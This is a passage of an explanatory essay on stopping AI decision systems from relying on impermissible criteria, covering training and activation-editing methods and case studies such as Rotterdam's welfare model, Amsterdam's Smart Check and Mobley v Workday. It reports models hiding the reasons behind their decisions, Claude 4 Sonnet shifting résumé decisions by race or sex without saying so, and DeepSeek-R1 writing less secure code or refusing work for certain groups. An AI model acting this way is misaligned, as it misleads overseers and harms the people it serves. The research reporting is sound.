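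Rate matching avoids most of this problem because it rewards decisions and leaves the reasoning alone. The model answers each version of a question many times, and each answer earns:

reward = −(*p* − *p*<sub>ref</sub>) × (*T* − *p*)

In the bank example, *p* would be the approval rate for one version of a file, *p*<sub>ref</sub> the target rate, and *T* would be 1 if this run approved the loan and 0 if it refused. Suppose the model approves the formal version 60% of the time and the informal one 40%, and the target is their average, 50%. For the formal version, the reward is −0.04 for approval and +0.06 for refusal. For the informal version, it is +0.06 for approval and −0.04 for refusal, so training moves both rates towards 50%.

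An average target would suit the bank because every loan file has some writing style, so there is no neutral version to copy. Imran and colleagues describe this option, but their experiments used the question without a cue as the target. In those experiments, rate matching did as well as output matching on held-out cues for Llama and better for GPT-OSS. It largely preserved how often the models mentioned cues, except that GPT-OSS mentioned the trained cue less often. For the bank, though, approval rates of 50% for every style would remove the effect of style but still leave each applicant's loan to chance.

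### Losing good reasons along with bad ones

A user who suggests an answer is sometimes right. Gupta and colleagues took questions that the models had answered wrongly and added a cue naming either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before activation training, Llama followed 66% of the correct cues and 57% of the wrong ones. Afterwards, it followed 18% of the correct cues and 15% of the wrong ones. All four methods weakened both kinds of cue by similar amounts. Adjusting the training targets to account for whether the cue was right mostly weakened the training's overall effect.

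A bank could run into the same problem if it trains its model to disregard stray remarks about holidays, because the model may also disregard a remark about a signed job offer. The bank should therefore hold out some permitted reasons from training too, and check that the model still takes them into account.

How well the training works also depends on where the cue appears. Gupta and colleagues put every training cue before the question. On Llama, activation training removed 92% of the effect of wrong cues in that position, but only 7% when the cue came at the very end of the prompt. They then tried output training with cues in four positions, which also protected against cues at the end but halved Llama's protection against cues at the start.

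The training also seems to leave in place the mechanism by which cues affect the model's answers. Gupta and colleagues identified a few components that carry a cue's influence to the answer. Resetting those components to the values they have without a cue corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training. Resetting random components in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

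In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed the reward to try to keep a model from discarding good cues. They told a small model, Qwen3-4B, that most people chose a certain option. That option was correct exactly half the time, so following the claim gained nothing on average. They rewarded the model for correct answers and penalised it for following the claim to a wrong one. They then tested it with appeals to authority, which it had not seen in training. Its accuracy rose from 61% to 74% when the appeal supported a wrong answer and from 70% to 89% when it supported the right one.

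This is more promising than consistency training for a developer who wants to keep good reasons. But accuracy without any cue also rose, from 66% to 81%, so much of the gain may come from better answers in general. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the cue they balanced, and that a model could still rely on other shortcuts in the data.

### Why data alone cannot identify a bad criterion

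A developer can only balance a cue they know about. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) describes a method meant to avoid this requirement. The researchers trained one model normally, collected the examples it got wrong, and trained a second model with extra weight on those examples. A model that relies on a shortcut tends to fail where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If the bank's first model relied on formal prose, its mistakes would include many informal writers who repaid, and these cases would have more influence on the second model's training.

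Liu and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on the group where it was least accurate. Across four image and text datasets, their method closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and a method that used every example's group label. But they still needed group labels for a small set of examples to tune it. The method also does little about a criterion that predicts accurately, because such a criterion causes few mistakes.

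Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that a learner needs outside help of this kind to separate features that have a stable connection with an outcome from those whose connection would change in other settings. Suppose debts and writing style both predict repayment in the bank's records. It could be that only debts would still predict repayment in other cities, or that only style would. Both cases can produce identical records, so a learner that sees only those records must reach the same conclusion in both and will be wrong in one. It needs extra information, such as which city each record came from, or an assumption about which features are stable.

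An open-ended rule also requires a person to judge which reasons are impermissible, because repayment records don't contain that information. Religion might predict repayment equally well in every city, and the bank would still have to exclude it.

### Editing a named attribute

One way to supply the judgement is to collect texts about people who differ in the forbidden attribute and use them to edit the model's activations. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* after finding that instructions were not enough. They had models screen résumés with names suggesting different races and sexes, and tried four versions of an instruction not to discriminate. The instructions did keep the gaps in interview rates close to zero in a simple test.

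Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details about the employer, such as the company's name, location and culture. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's preference for Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. These gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but came back when the employer wanted only the top 10% of candidates. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black and female candidates. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signals changed, but never mentioned race or sex in its reasoning.

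For the edit, they averaged the model's activations over texts about each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *u*, that represents race, and the edit moves every applicant to the midpoint, *b*, along it:

*v′* = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*) × *u*

Here *v* is the list of activations and ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is its position along the direction. If texts about Black people average 3 on this scale and texts about white people average 1, the edit sets every applicant's position to 2. Karvonen and Marks applied this edit for race and sex at every layer of four open models. The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1 point. The edited models scored 0.1 to 3.7 points lower on a general knowledge exam.

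The edit also carried over to a signal of race that did not appear in the texts used to create it. When résumés had no names but mentioned alumni groups of historically Black or mostly white colleges, the models again favoured those that mentioned the historically Black colleges, and the same edit reduced the gap. This suggests that editing can weaken the effect of an unlisted proxy if the proxy works through a listed attribute.

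Earlier results were less encouraging. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, searched two small models for the part of their activations that represented race, then replaced it with the average over four racial groups. This reduced Gemma 2B's bias by 57% in university admissions and 38% in hiring. An edit learned from admissions reduced the bias in hiring by 63%.

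But the same edit failed when Nguyen and Tan presented the applicant's details as a bulleted list. Gemma's acceptance rate for white applicants fell from 44% to 4%, and the results for the other groups were about as bad. When the file stated the applicant's race outright, the edit reduced bias no better than averaging all the activations at that layer. Transfer was even weaker on a Llama model. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited every layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited one. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

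Both methods start from an attribute the researchers chose, so a bank that edits its model to remove the influence of race has no reason to expect the model to stop preferring formal prose.

### General principles and specific rules

A written principle can cover a criterion without naming it. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models using feedback from another model, which judged answers against written principles. They compared detailed lists with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models trained on the single principle stopped expressing a desire for power, although the principle did not mention power. Detailed lists still gave better control over particular harms.

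That is a kind of transfer to an unlisted case, but the experiment concerned what chatbots wrote about their own wishes. A model could learn to say it has no interest in power and still approve formal writers three points more often.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes combining general aims with firm rules and short examples, often of hard requests near a rule's boundary. OpenAI argues that intelligence alone cannot settle value judgements and that specific guidance makes responses to similar requests more consistent. It also concedes that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. In October 2026 OpenAI said it was also exploring training methods meant to teach models why its principles matter. A model that had learned why religion is a bad reason to refuse a loan should also resist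 using some proxies for religion that nobody had named, so testing models on criteria left out of training would directly test this approach.

Models may still read the same principle differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between two legitimate values. They tested twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on these scenarios, and the models disagreed significantly on more than 70,000.

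Some of that disagreement is unsurprising, because the companies train their models on different rules and the researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult. The results for five OpenAI models are more informative because those models share one published specification. Cases where all five violated it were 5 to 13 times more common in scenarios with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues traced many of these cases to principles that contradicted each other or were too vague to apply. The three models that judged compliance agreed only moderately, so the count of violations also depends on how one reads the rule.

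### A procedure for the bank

The bank could combine these methods in five steps, but no one has yet tested how well they work together on its own loans. The evidence supports each step separately, and much of it comes from multiple-choice questions.

1. **Write the rule with reasons and examples.** As the court decisions suggest, the bank names several grounds with a reason for each and adds decided cases, including some where an unusual reason is acceptable. Kundu and colleagues' results favour using both general and specific guidance. Before training, the bank has several models apply the draft to invented files and rewrites the passages on which they disagree, since Zhang and colleagues found that disagreement often points to a fault in the rule.

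2. **Search for the criteria already in use.** An automated search with paired tests gives the bank a list of effects. People then decide which are permissible, because Lin and colleagues' proof rules out leaving that judgement to the loan records. The bank puts some of the bad criteria into the training and holds out the rest, preferably ones with large effects and of different kinds. It also sets aside a few good reasons, such as a signed job offer.

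3. **Train on decisions, with varied files.** The bank uses many wordings, because Chua and colleagues got about half as much transfer from one, and puts the details in different parts of the file, because Gupta and colleagues found that protection was usually much weaker when a cue came after the answer options instead of before them. It rewards matching decisions and leaves the stated reasoning alone, to avoid the concealment that Imran and colleagues observed. If it can access the model's activations, it can also edit out race or religion.

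4. **Measure each held-out criterion separately.** The bank compares the trained model with the original and the control, and checks that the good reasons still count. It uses its real instructions and file format, since Karvonen and Marks revived large effects by adding ordinary details about an employer, and Nguyen and Tan broke an edit by changing the layout. If the held-out effects have hardly moved, the bank should assume that the training covers only the criteria it named.

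5. **Search again from the beginning.** Training can strengthen a criterion, as it did with arguments for wrong answers on Llama, so the bank needs a fresh list of candidates as well as the old one. It should repeat the search after later updates too. Gupta and colleagues found that a short period of further training on ordinary instructions made every model follow cues more often. Once the bank changes its training in response to a held-out result, that criterion has become part of the training, and the next round needs new ones.

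## Investigations of systems in use

Companies and governments have used decision systems with much less checking than the bank's five steps would involve. Journalists, researchers and claimants later examined some of these systems, and in several cases somebody could have found the bad criterion much earlier.

### A word on a résumé and a nationality on a form

In 2014 Amazon's engineers began building a program that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Reuters reported in 2018, relying on five people familiar with the project, that the engineers had trained it on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. The program marked down graduates of two women's colleges and any résumé containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon made the program neutral to those terms, but it might still have sorted applicants by sex in other ways. It also favoured verbs such as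 "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon disbanded the team, and said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

Sex is a listed ground of discrimination in American employment law, and the word "women's" refers to it almost directly. "Executed" is a less obvious proxy for sex, and probably nobody would put it on a list of suspect words.

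Dutch equality law lists nationality as a prohibited ground, but in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, one of the tools that officials used to select parents for fraud investigations was a model that took account of whether someone was Dutch. Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The government resigned in 2021. It is uncertain how much of this the model caused. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, gives an algorithm a leading role in the scandal in *The Limits of Ethical AI*, but describes the extent of the model's role as unclear in its account of a similar system in Rotterdam.

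### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year. The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' impressions, such as comments on a person's appearance.

Lighthouse Reports spent two years getting access to Rotterdam's model and published its findings with WIRED in 2023. The city handed over the model and its code but refused to release the training data, then accidentally disclosed much of it in the source code of a page of charts.

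The journalists ran a paired test on the whole dataset. To test sex, for example, they made two copies of the data, one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman, and compared how many people in each scored above the high-risk threshold. The model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men, and people with poor Dutch about 2.2 times as often as people with good Dutch.

Changing one input at a time gave different results from comparing the groups as they were. Parents were 1.7 times as common among high-risk people as in the data overall, but giving everyone one child raised the share of people above the threshold by a factor of only 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other inputs associated with parenthood, such as past relationships. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only sex produced a gap of almost 0.02, because other inputs had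 partly offset the effect of sex.

Some of the criteria were ones no rule-writer would think to list. Many people had the language code "0", which the city could not explain, and they were overrepresented in the high-risk group. People with poor Dutch were also less likely to have a caseworker's comment about their attitude on file, and leaving out such comments slightly raised the score of a hypothetical migrant worker.

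Age influenced the score more than any other input, and younger people scored higher. But only 52 people in the training data (0.4%) were under 27, compared with about 7% of welfare recipients. The model may have learned to score young people higher from a few unusual cases.

Rotterdam could have found some of this itself. Its code included a script that checked whether people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented in the high-risk group, but the city confirmed that it never used the script. The script also did not check language, which had one of the strongest effects. The city's auditors had warned that using fluency in Dutch could lead to unwanted discrimination, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language to be indirect discrimination by origin. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, after other internal checks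 found bias that the city could not remove, and later acknowledged that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

The journalists did not know which people had broken the rules, so they could not compare error rates between groups. The model was not very accurate for anyone. By the city's own evaluation, it was only 50% better at finding fraud than picking people at random.

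### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam set out to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to replace caseworkers in choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, and more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find real problems in a higher share of them.

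Smart Check had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, along with likely proxies such as postcodes. It chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, and consulted outside experts and a council that included welfare recipients. The council persuaded the city to drop several inputs, then called for the project to stop.

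The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Then, in 2022, it ran the model on about a year of earlier applications and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later obtained the results for each group. Whether they look fair depends on the measure:

| Measure for the first model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
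| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fare worse on the last. An imperfect model generally can't equalise all four when the groups differ in how often their applications really need investigating. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

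To correct the model, the city used *reweighting*, which makes some past cases count for more in training than others. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula:

weight = (group's share of all cases × outcome's share of all cases) / share of cases with both

Suppose the records contain 50 Western and 50 non-Western applicants, and past investigators judged 20 of the Western applicants and 30 of the non-Western applicants worth investigating. Each of those 20 Western applicants then gets a weight of (0.5 × 0.5)/0.2, or 1.25, and each of those 30 non-Western applicants gets (0.5 × 0.5)/0.3, or 0.83. After weighting, each group contains the equivalent of 25 applicants judged worth investigating, so nationality no longer predicts that judgment. Amsterdam likewise raised the weights of Western applicants judged worth investigating and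 lowered those of their non-Western counterparts.

Reweighting seemed to work. The model now wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, and it had outperformed caseworkers in internal tests. The city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023, in which the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's public entry in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* has April to July.) The bias returned in the opposite direction:

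| Who or what chose the applications | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men, much as before |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. In November 2023 the city announced it was ending the pilot. It estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

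### Why the bias reversed

Nobody has established why the model flagged too many applicants or why its errors shifted towards women and Dutch nationals. The excess flagging probably arose because more than half of the cases in the training data were labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have fixed that with a higher threshold. The mismatch doesn't explain the shift in errors.

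Chance may account for some of the shift. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. If the rate for women were 22% higher, the model would have wrongly flagged about 146 women and 120 men, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. But most of the measured biases reversed together, which makes chance a weaker explanation for the whole pattern.

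The applicants in the pilot may also have differed from earlier ones, or the investigators may have judged them differently. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If investigators became more willing to clear women, for example, the model's flags for women would more often count as wrong even if the model had not changed.

Reweighting can itself move errors from one group to another. Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 datasets in which the true outcomes were known. When 13.5% of the minority group and 10% of the majority were positive cases, a standard model missed 30.7% of the minority's positive cases before reweighting and 36.8% afterwards, while its overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. With one type of model, the groups' miss rates differed by 0.3 points before reweighting and by 4.3 points in the other direction afterwards.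 A correction can therefore overshoot, but a test on past data would have detected that kind of reversal, whereas Amsterdam's appeared only in live use. The simulated models also used group membership as an input, which Smart Check did not.

For the same reason, a paired test that changed only an applicant's sex would have found nothing in Smart Check. A tester would have needed to find out which of the 15 inputs differed between women and men and how each affected the score. Lighthouse Reports' figures are differences in error rates between groups, so they don't identify the criterion responsible.

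The most useful extra step would have been to run the reweighted model on new applications while caseworkers still made the decisions, as the city had run the first model on old applications. This might have revealed the reversal before it affected anyone. It would also have let the city compare the model directly with caseworkers, which was impossible in the pilot because the model had replaced them.

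Testing a wider range of groups would have helped too. Lighthouse Reports found that the first model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that reweighting by nationality widened this gap. The city later said it had not checked whether applicants had children. Parenthood is not among the grounds in the Dutch equality law, so a test based on the legal list would have missed the gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that fixing bias against migrants overall could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain districts, worse off without anyone noticing.

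After ending the pilot, the city went back to its caseworkers, who were also biased. By the city's own figures, they wrongly investigated women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Code for Tibet

A language model can treat people differently even in a task where few testers would look for discrimination. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test in which the security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, to write software for various imaginary clients. The client's identity was irrelevant to the task.

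When the prompt named no client, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs had security flaws, compared with 16% for a Western open model, according to Lawfare. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also reports significant increases when prompts mentioned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim ethnic group, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. Its hidden reasoning before a refusal often included a detailed plan for the program.

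Many discrimination laws list ethnicity and religion, but a company testing a coding assistant would probably check that its programs work without checking that they work equally well for everyone. A client who received a less secure program would have no obvious reason to suspect discrimination.

The size of the effect on security is uncertain. CrowdStrike tested 121 variations of the prompt on 50 tasks each and sent every request five times. The Tibet variation produced 68 flawed programs out of 250, where the baseline rate would give about 48. If the baseline also comes from 250 programs, chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, so 120 comparisons with the baseline should produce a few such gaps. CrowdStrike does not describe its significance tests or any correction for the number of comparisons. Another language model judged whether the programs were vulnerable, and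 it agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 85. The refusals are stronger evidence, because the gap between 45% and almost none is far too large to be chance.

CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding such risks. Nobody seems to have independently replicated its result on code. The closest study, *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), compared models' answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed significantly from those of mostly Western models, but the answers from the version hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. On sensitive American topics, neither version's answers stood out. This supports the idea that the model treats Chinese political topics differently, but it is not evidence about code. It also suggests that a company should test the exact version it plans to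 use.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's line may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things in general. This explanation is plausible, but CrowdStrike did not test it.

### Three years of *Mobley v Workday*

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, an American company, and blames its automated screening for his rejections. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. The case now covers several tools. One, Candidate Skills Match, assesses how well an applicant's skills fit a job, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Others came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024.

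In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of a nationwide group of applicants. PPC Land's *workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit* reports that she later included people screened by HiredScore's features and left the differences between the algorithms for a later stage. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over unequal outcomes. The plaintiffs were still pursuing the age claim in June.

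On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin rejected most of Workday's latest attempt to narrow the case. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she kept a claim about "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it. Workday denies the allegations and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

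An employment gap is a good example of an unlisted criterion. Employers might see it as a sign of rusty skills, but it may also reflect an illness or a disability. The plaintiffs allege that the software penalises such gaps. The judge has allowed them to try to prove this but has not ruled that it is true.

*Mobley v. Workday, Inc* has revealed very little about which criteria Workday's software uses. In a 2025 order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Workday's statement that it had no records of group membership for the data it had used to check certain models for bias. In May 2026 the court refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests or its customers' applicant data. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), the customers own the applicant data, and attorney-client privilege protects the tests because Workday's lawyers selected the underlying data. The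 second ruling gives companies a reason to run fairness tests through their lawyers, which would make the results harder for anyone else to check.

### What outsiders get to see

Most of these problems could have come to light sooner, often at little cost.

| System | Criterion or gap | Did the law name it? | Earlier test that might have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | The word "women's", certain verbs | Sex, but not the words | Remove or replace the words and rescore |
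| Dutch childcare benefits | Nationality | Yes | Read the list of inputs |
| Rotterdam | Poor Dutch, sex, missing comments | Sex only | Use the city's own script, with more inputs |
| Amsterdam | Cause unknown; gaps by nationality, sex and parenthood | Not parenthood | Run the reweighted model silently on new cases |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The client's group or location | Some of the groups, but hardly for code | Vary the client, including harmless placebos |
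| Workday | Unknown; employment gaps alleged | Disability, but not gaps | Add a gap to otherwise identical applications |

The computer scientist Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred". Amsterdam's pilot supports this, because the city's careful testing beforehand did not predict the pilot's errors. But anyone with Rotterdam's model file could have measured its penalty for poor Dutch before the city scored anyone.

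Investigations can document consequences, such as debts and stressful home visits, that a laboratory test can only estimate. They can also uncover criteria, such as an unexplained language code, that exist only because of how one organisation keeps its records. A tester working with invented files would be unlikely to include such criteria.

Finding the cause usually requires access to the system, which few organisations grant. Of the dozens of cities contacted, only Rotterdam provided its model, code and technical documents. Amsterdam could not legally share applicants' records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests and returned only totals, which the journalists had to take partly on trust. In the United States, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked many government agencies about a private company's fraud-detection system. The Markup's *it takes a small miracle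 to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) reports that many never replied. The plaintiffs in the Idaho and Houston lawsuits faced similar secrecy.

These cases also can't show how common the problem is. Journalists choose systems that look suspicious or whose owners cooperate, and applicants can sue only if they know that software screened them. The systems investigated may be unusually bad, or the worst ones may belong to organisations that refuse all requests. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of decisions at a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations of such systems exist.

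A regulator with a legal right to see each model and its results could get a better estimate by testing systems drawn at random from a public register. The register's descriptions would not be enough. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still states that it treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry does not mention the pilot's results.
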